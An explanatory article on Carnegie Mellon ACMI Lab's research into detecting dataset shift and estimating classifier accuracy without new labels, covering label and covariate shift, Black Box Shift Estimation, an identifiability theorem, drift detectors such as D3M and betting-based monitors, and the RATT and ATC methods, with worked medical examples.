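# Detecting dataset shift and predicting out-of-distribution accuracy: the work of Carnegie Mellon's ACMI Lab

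## What unlabeled data can reveal when the data change

Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. Much of the research on it concerns classifiers, models that assign each input (a chest X-ray, a product review) to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers normally judge a classifier by holding back some labeled examples from training and measuring its accuracy on them. This is a fair guide to future accuracy as long as future inputs come from the same distribution. But the distribution may change when an epidemic starts or a hospital replaces its scanners, and usually nobody has labeled the new inputs, because the classifier is meant to save people that work.

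The Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab at Carnegie Mellon University says on its website that machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently" when their inputs change. It aims to detect the shift, measure it and correct the classifier, but acknowledges that the problem is impossible to solve without assumptions. The lab's director, Zachary Lipton, is also chief technology officer of Abridge, a company whose software listens to medical consultations and completes the paperwork, according to the lab's page *Zachary Lipton*. His role there may explain why so many of the lab's examples are about disease.

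Lipton is an author of all the main papers here, and Saurabh Garg is first author of the last three. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) laid the groundwork. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting a shift, and *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) examined a standard way of correcting for one. *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) bounded a model's error using unlabeled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimated accuracy after a shift, and *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested methods of adapting a model to one.

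The typical setting includes a labeled sample from the source distribution p, which the training data come from, an unlabeled sample from the target distribution q, which the model is used on, and an already trained classifier f. *RATT* is an exception because its unlabeled data come from the source. If x is the input and y is its true label, then p(y) is the label marginal, or the proportion of each class, p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input.

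### Covariate shift and label shift

Lipton and colleagues open with the example of a pneumonia detector. A hospital trains it in August on the previous year's chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia, and for several months it flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. Because the detector has not changed, the X-rays must have. The staff want to know how many patients really have pneumonia and whether the detector is still accurate, but they can't determine either from the flagged share alone. A detector trained when the disease was rare should tend to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases, so the true rate may well be above 5%.

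Learning more from unlabeled data requires an assumption about what stayed the same. Under label shift, the class proportions change, so q(y) differs from p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, pneumonia is more common in January than in August, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the probability of each label given the input does not, so q(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, a clinic may now see older patients with more shadows on their X-rays, but the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray is the same as before.

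The direction of cause and effect gives some indication of which assumption fits. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, associates label shift with predicting causes from their effects, and covariate shift with predicting effects from their causes. Diseases cause symptoms, so diagnosis fits label shift. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a pneumonia detector whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but in an epidemic a coughing patient is more likely to have it. Covariate shift doesn't fit this case because it assumes that the probability of pneumonia given a cough stays the same.

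### Black Box Shift Estimation

Under label shift, a developer can estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's predictions, even when many of those predictions are wrong. Lipton and colleagues call their method for doing this Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) because it needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs.

Write ŷ = f(x) for the predicted class. The prediction depends on the true class only through the input. So if each class looks the same in source and target, the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates in both:

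q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y)

These rates make up the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class when each class is the true one. The developer measures it on labeled source data kept out of training. On the target, the predictions of class i come from members of every class, in proportion to how many there are and how often the classifier puts them in class i:

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j)

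The left side is a count on unlabeled data. The rates on the right come from the source, so only the new proportions q(y = j) are unknown. With k classes, this gives k linear equations in k unknowns, which are solved by multiplying the vector of predicted-class rates by the inverse of the confusion matrix. Dividing each new proportion by the old one gives the importance weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y), which is how much a source example of that class should count when it stands in for target data.

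The derivation needs three assumptions. First, label shift must hold. Second, every class in the target must also occur in the source, because the confusion matrix has no column for a disease absent from the source data. Third, the matrix must be invertible, which with two classes means only that the classifier flags ill and healthy people at different rates. Under these assumptions, the predicted-class rates change if and only if the class proportions do, so the same outputs can also be used to detect a shift.

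Accuracy is not on the list. The classifier can be biased or poorly calibrated, and the estimates still converge on the truth as both samples grow. A weak classifier does cost data, though. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the weights by a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

where n is the number of labeled source examples, m the number of unlabeled target examples, and σ a measure of how far the confusion matrix is from being non-invertible. If the classifier barely separates two classes, σ is close to zero and the bound blows up. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, an older method that matches the inputs themselves. BBSE's error fell faster as the data grew. The kernel code became impractical beyond about 8,000 examples, because it has to invert a matrix with a row for every example.

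After submitting the 2018 paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had a version of the correction in 1966. Moreo treats BBSE as a rediscovery of "adjusted classify and count", a 2008 method for estimating class proportions. The 2018 paper added the error bounds and the application to inputs as large as images. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that a maximum-likelihood method does better in experiments, and traced the gap to information that BBSE discards. BBSE in its basic form records only the most likely class, so it counts a 51% pneumonia prediction the same as a 99% one. The maximum-likelihood method uses the probabilities themselves, but they have to be calibrated, meaning that they match the observed rates.

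The main weakness is the label-shift assumption, because a developer can use source data to check whether the confusion matrix is invertible but not to learn how the target will differ. Garg and colleagues note in *RLSbench* that even disease outbreaks, the textbook case, can violate the assumption. During COVID-19, the positive rate changed along with treatment protocols, the age of the infected and the genetics of the virus. They therefore study "relaxed label shift", where the appearance of each class may also change somewhat. Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check: weight the source examples by the estimated w and test whether they now resemble the target inputs. A mismatch is much stronger evidence against label shift than a match is for it.

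### One cough rate, two accuracies

An invented example shows how much the choice of assumption matters. An illness affects 10% of patients in the source data. Cough occurs in 90% of the ill and 10% of the well, and the classifier predicts illness for every patient who coughs. Out of 1,000 patients, 180 cough, half of them ill and half well. The classifier is right about the 90 ill patients who cough and the 810 well patients who do not, so its accuracy is 90%.

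In the target, 340 patients out of 1,000 cough. Nobody has diagnosed them.

| Per 1,000 patients | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, ill | 90 | 270 | 170 |
| Cough, well | 90 | 70 | 170 |
| No cough, ill | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| No cough, well | 810 | 630 | 652 |
| All ill patients | 100 | 300 | 178 |
| Correct predictions | 900 | 900 | 822 |

Under label shift, the ill still cough 90% of the time and the well 10%. If 34% of people now cough and π is the new prevalence of illness, then 0.34 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = 0.30. This calculation is BBSE with two classes. The classifier's accuracy stays at 90% only because it is equally accurate on the ill and the well. Otherwise, the change in prevalence would have changed its accuracy.

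Under covariate shift, the probability of illness among patients with a cough, and among those without one, stays the same. Half of the coughing patients are still ill, and so are 10 in 820 of the others, or about 1.2%. Prevalence is therefore 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.012, or about 18%, and accuracy drops to about 82%.

Importance weights give the same answers. In the source data, the classifier makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients, of which 90 are false alarms and 10 are missed cases. Under label shift, the weights depend on class. Ill patients get a weight of 3 (30% divided by 10%) and well patients get 0.78, so the false alarms count as 70 mistakes and the missed cases as 30, for a total of 100. Under covariate shift, the weights depend on the input. Patients who cough get a weight of 1.89 (34% divided by 18%) and those who don't get 0.80, so the false alarms count as 170 and the missed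 cases as 8, for a total of 178.

The partial check doesn't help here, because weighting the source by class and weighting it by input both reproduce the 34% cough rate exactly. Weighting by class can match any rate between 10% and 90%, and weighting by input matches the target rate by construction. With richer inputs, the check could more easily rule out label shift, which requires the target inputs to be a blend of the known patterns for each class. It still couldn't rule out covariate shift when the source covers the same range of inputs as the target.

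### The impossibility result

A million unlabeled patient records would let us estimate the 34% more precisely, but they would not show which column of the table is the true one. Garg and colleagues formalized this as a theorem in their 2022 paper. Suppose we know the source distribution p(x, y) and the target input distribution q(x) exactly. Then the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible q(y|x).

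One direction of the proof is immediate, since anyone who has q(y|x) can compute any classifier's error. For the other direction, suppose that two versions of q(y|x) both fit everything observed but disagree on some inputs. Consider a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and class 1 wherever the first makes it less likely. On every input where the versions disagree, this classifier is wrong more often under the first. Its accuracy therefore differs between the two versions, and the observed data cannot show which value is correct.

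No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works under every kind of shift. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift determines q(y|x) and so makes accuracy identifiable, but a method that is right under one will in general be wrong under the other. This limit also applies to Average Thresholded Confidence, the estimator that the same paper proposes. It uses only the classifier's outputs, which are identical in the two target columns, so it must give the same estimate for both.

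The conclusion of the paper's worked example, which uses two overlapping bell curves, is too strong. It states that every classifier's error under covariate shift differs from its error under label shift, and always in the same direction. There seems to be a sign error in the last line of the algebra. In the cough table, a classifier that always predicts "well" would score 70% under label shift and 82% under covariate shift, the opposite order from the cough rule. A classifier between these two can score the same under both shifts. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the two answers differ.

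Moreo proves that, for two classes, estimating a classifier's accuracy is no easier than inferring the labels it is computed from, even though accuracy is a single number. A perfect accuracy estimator that works on any subset of the data would also yield the class proportions and a calibrated classifier, and a perfect solution to either of those problems would yield accuracy. In the cough case, anyone who knew the classifier's accuracy separately for patients with and without a cough could work out how many in each group are ill.

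The change in the cough rate gave the staff some warning. Suppose instead that the rate stays at 18%, but a harmless cold now accounts for most of the coughing, so that 10% of coughing patients have the illness where 50% did before. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 83%, but the inputs look the same as before. A change in q(y|x) alone cannot be detected from unlabeled inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states this limit for data streams, counting a change as detectable without labels only if the inputs change as well. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of such a case in two domains, in which every monitoring metric changed by exactly zero. This result is mainly a check on the software, since a quantity computed from the inputs alone cannot change when they do not.

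The same obstacle arises for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) require the set to contain the true label at a chosen rate for every class. Returning all the labels every time would meet this requirement but would be uninformative. They construct two target distributions that produce identical observable data but call for different sets, so any rule that meets the requirement on both must return needlessly large sets on one of them. Assuming covariate shift or label shift can restore the guarantees. Without such an assumption, the missing information has to come from target labels. With K classes, setting each class's cutoff to within ε takes on the order of log K / ε² labeled examples per class.

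## Detecting a shift and judging whether it does harm

The impossibility result is about accuracy. Detecting a change in the inputs is easier, because the developer has both samples of inputs and only needs to know whether they come from the same distribution. The standard tool is a two-sample test. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm when the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

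Two-sample tests are well established for a single number, such as a patient's age. But an image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tests that compare them all at once lose power as their number grows. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues therefore reduce each input to a few numbers before running a two-sample test. Most of the paper compares ways of doing this reduction.

### Ways of reducing an image

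The baseline uses the raw pixel values without reduction, 784 per image in MNIST and 3,072 in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Principal component analysis replaces the pixel values with the 32 weighted sums of them that vary most across the source images. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image to 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

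The classifier can also do the reduction. Black Box Shift Estimation had already used the frequencies of predicted classes to detect label shift. Rabanser and colleagues tried both the predicted class and the full list of ten class probabilities on many kinds of shift.

The last candidate is a domain classifier, a model that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. It is trained on half of each sample and tested on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, it can't do better than chance on average. Its weakness is that it needs data for both training and testing. With 10 inputs from each side, it trains on 10 and must classify at least 9 of the other 10 correctly to detect a shift at the 5% significance level. With 100 from each side, it needs 61 correct out of 100.

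### The winning method

The best detector overall applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the classifier's ten class probabilities. For the digit 0, for example, the test uses one curve for the source images and one for the target images. Each curve shows, for every value z, the share of images to which the classifier assigns a probability of at most z of being a 0, and it rises from 0% to 100%. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

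Repeating the test for ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so the detector raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.005. The correction is strict, but it keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another. These tests are dependent because the ten probabilities always add up to 1.

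With n images on each side, a p-value below 0.005 requires a gap of about

1.73 · √(2/n)

The required gap is 24 percentage points for 100 images, 8 for 1,000 and 2.4 for 10,000. It keeps shrinking as the sample grows, so a large enough sample makes even a trivial shift detectable.

The gap also measures how many inputs have moved, not how far. Suppose the classifier gave its predicted class a probability of 99% on every source image and 98% on every target image. The curves could then be up to 100 points apart even if no prediction had changed.

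### How many shifts it caught

Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added random noise to images, or rotated, moved and enlarged them. They also removed images of one class and made adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier. Some shifts combined two of these. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of shifts detected for each number of target images available.

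| What the test compares | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Autoencoder, trained | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Autoencoder, untrained | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted class | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

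The result is convenient because anyone who has deployed a classifier already has its probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues also tried maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all the numbers at once by checking whether images within a sample resemble each other more than images across samples. It worked best with the untrained autoencoder, detecting 43% of shifts from 100 images and 61% from 1,000. They stopped at 1,000 images because the test compares every pair.

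The averages depend heavily on the mix of shifts. When every target image was a zero and some were also distorted, the winning method detected the shift in every run with only 20 images. It detected the faintest noise in 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images. Each type of shift had 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so 10% is 3 detections, and a test at the 5% significance level could produce one or two by chance.

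Removing images of class 0 is pure label shift, yet the winning method detected it in only 7% of runs with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The gap between the curves that the test needs at each sample size explains most of this. Class 0 starts as about 10% of the images, so removing a tenth of it lowers its share by about 1 point, removing half by about 5, and removing all of it by 10. If the classifier is nearly always right, the largest gap between the curves is about as big as that drop. With 100 images, the test should then detect none of the three removals, with 1,000 only the complete one, and with 10,000 all but the smallest, which gives detection rates of 0%, 33% and 67%. A disease that affects 1% of patients would be similarly hard to monitor, because even a doubling of cases would move the curves by only about a point.

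These results come from two datasets of small, tidy images with artificial shifts. Any dimensionality reduction also discards information, so the method can in principle miss a shift that affects only the discarded information. Rabanser and colleagues think this is unlikely unless someone arranges it deliberately, and they do not offer the method as a defense against attackers.

### Shifts that do no harm

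Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected made no difference to classification accuracy. One was in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. They trained a classifier on views between 0° and 175° and tested it on views between 180° and 355°. The detector flagged the change, but the classifier was as accurate on the new views as on the old ones.

The other case was surprising because the detector also flagged MNIST's standard division into training and test images, which researchers had treated as random. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most typical of the test set were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centered. A separate test on the sixes' pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is real, but it is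 hard to see and appears harmless.

Rabanser and colleagues propose using some labels to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The domain classifier ranks the new inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the target. A person labels those at the top, and the developer measures the original classifier's accuracy on them. If accuracy is much lower than on source data, the shift is probably harmful.

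They report that this takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there are inputs, or about 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 inputs. With so few labels, the estimate is imprecise. If the true accuracy is 90%, for example, 50 labels give a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The check also measures accuracy only on the most unusual inputs. If a faulty scanner spoils 10% of the images, the top of the ranking may consist entirely of spoiled ones, and accuracy there will look far worse than it is overall. Labeling 50 target inputs at random would give an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, but only about five of them would come from the faulty scanner. The ranking is therefore more useful for finding out what has gone wrong, while a random sample is better for measuring how much it affects overall accuracy.

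### Alarms for failure instead of shift

A hospital that gets an alarm for every new camera angle will soon ignore the alarms. One way to avoid this is to use a detector that responds only to changes likely to reduce accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, D3M, which needs no target labels and no access to the training data once the model is in use.

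D3M looks for disagreement among the many classifiers that fit the source data about equally well. These classifiers mostly agree on familiar inputs. If they disagree more on new inputs, the training data did not determine the right answers for those inputs, and the deployed classifier may be wrong. D3M gives the classifier a final layer that produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of fixed scores. For each batch of inputs, it draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from this distribution, computes how often each set differs from the classifier's normal predictions, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It first does this on 1,000 random batches of held-out source data to establish the normal range. If the rate for a new batch is higher than, for example, 90% of the source rates, D3M raises an alarm.

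The theory assumes that the correct label for each input has not changed, which is a strict form of covariate shift. If accuracy then falls, the deployed classifier must disagree more with at least one classifier that fits the source data well, the one that is always right (assuming that the model could represent it). But a rise in disagreement doesn't imply a fall in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues try to establish this implication by requiring disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the classifier's source error and κ is a limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between source and target. No shift can meet this condition, because the probability of the set of inputs on which two classifiers disagree can't rise by more than κ. A D3M alarm is therefore a sign that the classifier's accuracy has become uncertain, not proof that it has dropped. D3M can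 also miss harmful shifts. If the other classifiers that fit the source data well already disagree with the deployed one as much on the source as on the target, the chance of detecting a harmful shift is about as low as the false-alarm rate, however large the sample. This is less likely when the deployed classifier is more accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. Given 50 inputs, it detected 69% of shifts between hospitals in heart-disease records, 74% of shifts from CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version of its test set, and 99% of shifts to tissue slides from a new hospital. The output-based test from *Failing Loudly* detected 46%, 12% and 87%. The comparison somewhat favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on held-out source data and chose settings partly for a high detection rate on the shifts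 being tested. A hospital can't choose settings that way for a shift it hasn't seen yet.

A dataset of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, used to train a model to predict death within 14 days, is more relevant to the objection. The model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms while the other detectors raised more. When Nguyen and colleagues instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell and every detector flagged the change. D3M's advantage on these records was therefore that it raised fewer alarms when the change was harmless.

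### Paying for a few labels

Another approach is to keep collecting a small number of true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines these with many labels produced by another model. The method estimates the average error since deployment and raises an alarm once it is clearly above the source error plus a tolerance the developer chooses.

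The labels from the other model may be wrong, so the method corrects them with the true labels. Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabeled inputs. On the inputs that a person has also labeled, they give 10%, but the true labels give 15%. The synthetic labels are 5 points too optimistic there, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the synthetic labels are poor, because their errors cancel out between the two groups. Better synthetic labels only make it less noisy. A further setting weights the synthetic labels by how informative they have been so far.

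The method needs no assumption about the kind of shift, so it still works when the correct labels themselves change. But the labeled inputs must be a random sample of current ones. If doctors labeled only the cases they found doubtful, the correction would be wrong.

In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues had one true label and 15 unlabeled inputs at each step. On images with gradually increasing noise, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor, which adds synthetic labels to the true ones, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no labels never did. For a language model answering questions that became harder, the error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one using only true labels did so at about step 530. Adding synthetic labels therefore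 brought the alarm 30 to 40 steps earlier than true labels alone, a useful but modest gain.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 600 steps, then jumps to 30%, and the tolerance is an increase of 5 points. Even if the error rate were known exactly, the average would take another 200 steps to cross the 15% limit. The method therefore suits lasting deterioration better than sudden failure after a long good record.

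### Testing every day

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If a hospital tests each day's X-rays separately at this level, it can expect up to 18 false alarms a year even without a shift, and the chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days can reach 95%. The Bonferroni correction in *Failing Loudly* accounts for testing ten probabilities on one day, but not for repeating the tests every day, and Rabanser and colleagues left continuous monitoring to future work. D3M has the same problem because its threshold also applies to one batch at a time.

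The monitor that Zhang and colleagues propose uses error bounds that hold at all steps simultaneously, so the developer can set the probability that it will ever raise a false alarm, however long it runs. They usually set this probability to 25%, which is lenient for a single test but applies to the monitor's entire run.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, control a different quantity, the average time until a false alarm. Their method needs no labels and treats monitoring as a betting game. Before each new observation, an algorithm chooses a scoring function that should give higher scores if the data have shifted. The return r is the new observation's score minus the average score on a calibration set, a sample from before any shift. The accumulated wealth M is then updated by

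Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

where M starts at zero and λ, which they set to 0.5, is the size of the bet. Each step adds one new unit of money and bets with the total. If nothing has changed, the returns average zero and the expected wealth is just the money paid in. An alarm threshold of 300 therefore takes at least 300 observations to reach on average. If a shift produced a steady return of 0.4, wealth would pass 300 after only 22 observations.

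This lets the algorithm change what it tests for, as long as it chooses the score before seeing the next observation. As data arrive, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly estimate when a shift may have begun and retrain a domain classifier to tell earlier observations from later ones. One version uses embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text or image. In another, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

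The guarantee requires independent observations and a calibration set that the scoring function never uses. It holds exactly only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, though in simulations 30 examples were usually enough. On restaurant reviews and bird photographs with artificial shifts, the best adaptive monitors detected the change faster than monitors designed for a fixed kind of change. In the reviews, they were faster even when the fixed monitor was given a description of the actual shift.

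They also tried the method on an AI scribe (software that drafts clinical notes from consultations) at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated its model in February 2026. Zhou and colleagues compared the AI's drafts with the rheumatologists' edited versions, using 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Every adaptive monitor detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones, and those using embeddings were fastest. However, each test stream drew notes at random from the two periods instead of keeping their original order, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would perform with seasonal patterns or repeat visits by the same patient.

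The version with yes-or-no questions was slower but gave the hospital's staff results they could act on. On average, questions about unneeded content in the drafts, or its removal, applied to 79% of notes before the detected change and 60% after. Many rheumatologists said that the update had improved the notes, so the alarm was correct but the change was mostly welcome. Questions about clinical corrections, such as wrong medication details, rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. That could mean that the new drafts contained more clinical mistakes, or that doctors caught more of them because they had less clutter to delete. To tell which, someone would have to check the drafts against the consultations.

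## Estimating accuracy without new labels

Correctly detecting a shift does not measure how often the classifier is now wrong. Two of the lab's papers use unlabeled inputs to assess a classifier's performance. *RATT* gives an upper limit on a classifier's error on the source distribution, before any shift. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy on a shifted target distribution, but without a guarantee.

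### RATT: a guarantee from random labels

Developers can measure source error on held-out labeled examples, but this leaves fewer examples for training, and the estimate becomes less reliable each time they reuse the held-out examples to choose between models. Learning theorists instead bound the gap between training error and true error, typically based on how complicated a pattern the model could fit. These bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks, which can memorize their entire training set.

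Garg and colleagues measure how much the network has actually memorized. RATT stands for "randomly assign, train and track". The developer gives each input in an unlabeled source batch a random label, adds the batch to the correctly labeled ("clean") training data and trains as usual. With two classes, a classifier that has learned nothing from the random labels gets about half of them wrong, while one that has memorized them gets fewer wrong. If it fits the clean labels but not the random ones, its true error must be low. With probability at least 1 − δ,

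true error ≤ clean error + 1 − 2 × random-label error + sampling term

Both errors on the right are training errors. For m randomly labeled and n clean examples, the sampling term is

(√2 × random-label error + 2 + m/2n) · √(log(4/δ)/m)

Suppose a classifier gets 3% of the clean labels and 46% of the random labels wrong. The first part of the bound is 3% + 100% − 2 × 46% = 11%. With 10,000 random and 50,000 clean examples, the sampling term at 90% certainty adds about 5 points, so the true error is at most about 16%.

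The proof has three steps. First, about half of the random labels are wrong. If a classifier makes as few training errors as possible, its error on these mislabeled inputs is no higher than on new mislabeled ones, apart from sampling noise. With two classes, a prediction that disagrees with a wrong label is correct, so the error on new mislabeled inputs is 100% minus the true error. The true error is therefore at most 100% minus the error on the mislabeled half of the batch. Second, nobody knows which inputs are mislabeled, but the random-label error is the average of the errors on the two halves. Third, the correctly labeled half is just like the clean data, so its error is also about 3%. For the average to be 46%, the error on the mislabeled half must be 89%, so the true error is at most 11%.

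If the network fits every random label, the random-label error is zero and the bound is at least 100%, which is uninformative. In practice, networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so the developer can stop training before the network memorizes many of the wrong ones.

The proof needs an extra assumption for deep networks. Its first step holds for a classifier with the fewest possible training errors, and Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained by gradient descent. For deep networks, they assume that the error on mislabeled training inputs is no higher than the error on new mislabeled inputs, up to sampling noise. This is plausible late in training, when networks memorize their training data, and early in training, when they behave much like linear models. The bound held in all of the experiments.

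On IMDb film reviews, which are either positive or negative, RATT predicted that the language model BERT would be at least 79.8% accurate, and its true accuracy was 88.0%. For a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, it predicted at least 76.4%, and the true accuracy was 88.9%. But the CIFAR-10 prediction leaves out a sampling term of 30.7 points, so the full guarantee is only about 46%. The bound also weakens as classes are added. Each point of memorization lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 2 points with two classes and by 10 points with ten.

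Training with the random labels also lowers accuracy somewhat. BERT could reach 92.5% and the ResNet 92.3% when trained on the clean data alone. In the worked example, a developer with 50,000 labeled examples could instead hold back 1,000 and measure the error to within about 2 percentage points. Garg and colleagues do not propose RATT as a general replacement for held-out data. Its main contribution is theoretical, since it bounds a large network's error using what the network fit in training, rather than everything it could have fit.

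The guarantee does not hold for a shifted target. If the unlabeled inputs came from the target, the correctly labeled half would no longer resemble the clean data. The classifier's error on that half might be 20% instead of 3%, which would make the bound 17 points too low.

### ATC: counting confident predictions

The obvious way to estimate accuracy on a shifted target is to average the classifier's confidence in its predictions there. This average equals the accuracy if confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers calibrate them. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For example, if two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence is 98%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 88% without changing the predicted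 class. But developers have to choose the constant using source data, and a network calibrated on that data is often overconfident on the target.

ATC uses confidence only to sort inputs into two groups. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs. The predicted target accuracy is the share of target inputs above this threshold. For example, if source accuracy is 80%, then 20% of source inputs fall below the threshold. If 35% of target inputs fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 65%. The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the number of inputs below the threshold equals the number of errors.

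Garg and colleagues tried two confidence scores, the largest class probability and negative entropy. Negative entropy depends on all the class probabilities and is highest when one class has nearly all of the probability. The table compares the entropy version with average confidence and with a disagreement baseline, which trains the same model twice and estimates the error as the rate at which the two copies disagree. The table gives the mean absolute estimation error in percentage points after calibration.

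| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
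| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and its natural shifts include a newly collected test set. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's categories into broader classes, so the target data can contain kinds of animal or object that were missing from training. ATC had the lowest error in every row, but an error of 18 points could mean predicting 78% accuracy when the true accuracy is 60%. Calibration usually reduced ATC's error, though on ImageNet's synthetic corruptions it raised the error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

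### When ATC is exact and when it is too optimistic

The impossibility result implies that ATC must fail on some shifts. Garg and colleagues analyze a simple model in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. Each input has a reliable feature, whose sign always gives the correct class, and a spurious feature, whose sign gives the correct class only some of the time. A linear classifier uses both features.

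Suppose the reliable feature's strength is spread evenly between 1 and 11, and the classifier gives the spurious feature a fixed weight of 3. When the spurious feature points the wrong way, the classifier is wrong if the reliable feature's strength is below 3, which happens for 20% of such inputs. Confidence depends on how far the combined score is from zero. ATC sets the threshold at a distance of 1 because the inputs with scores closer to zero than that, whose strengths are between 2 and 4, also make up 20% of this group. When the spurious feature points the right way, the score is at least 4, so the classifier is correct and its confidence is above the threshold.

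If the spurious feature is right for 90% of source inputs, and the classifier errs on 20% of the other 10%, the source error is 2%. If the feature is right for only half of the target inputs, the error rises to 10%. The share of inputs below the threshold also rises to 10%, so ATC's estimate is exact. It stays exact no matter how often the spurious feature is wrong.

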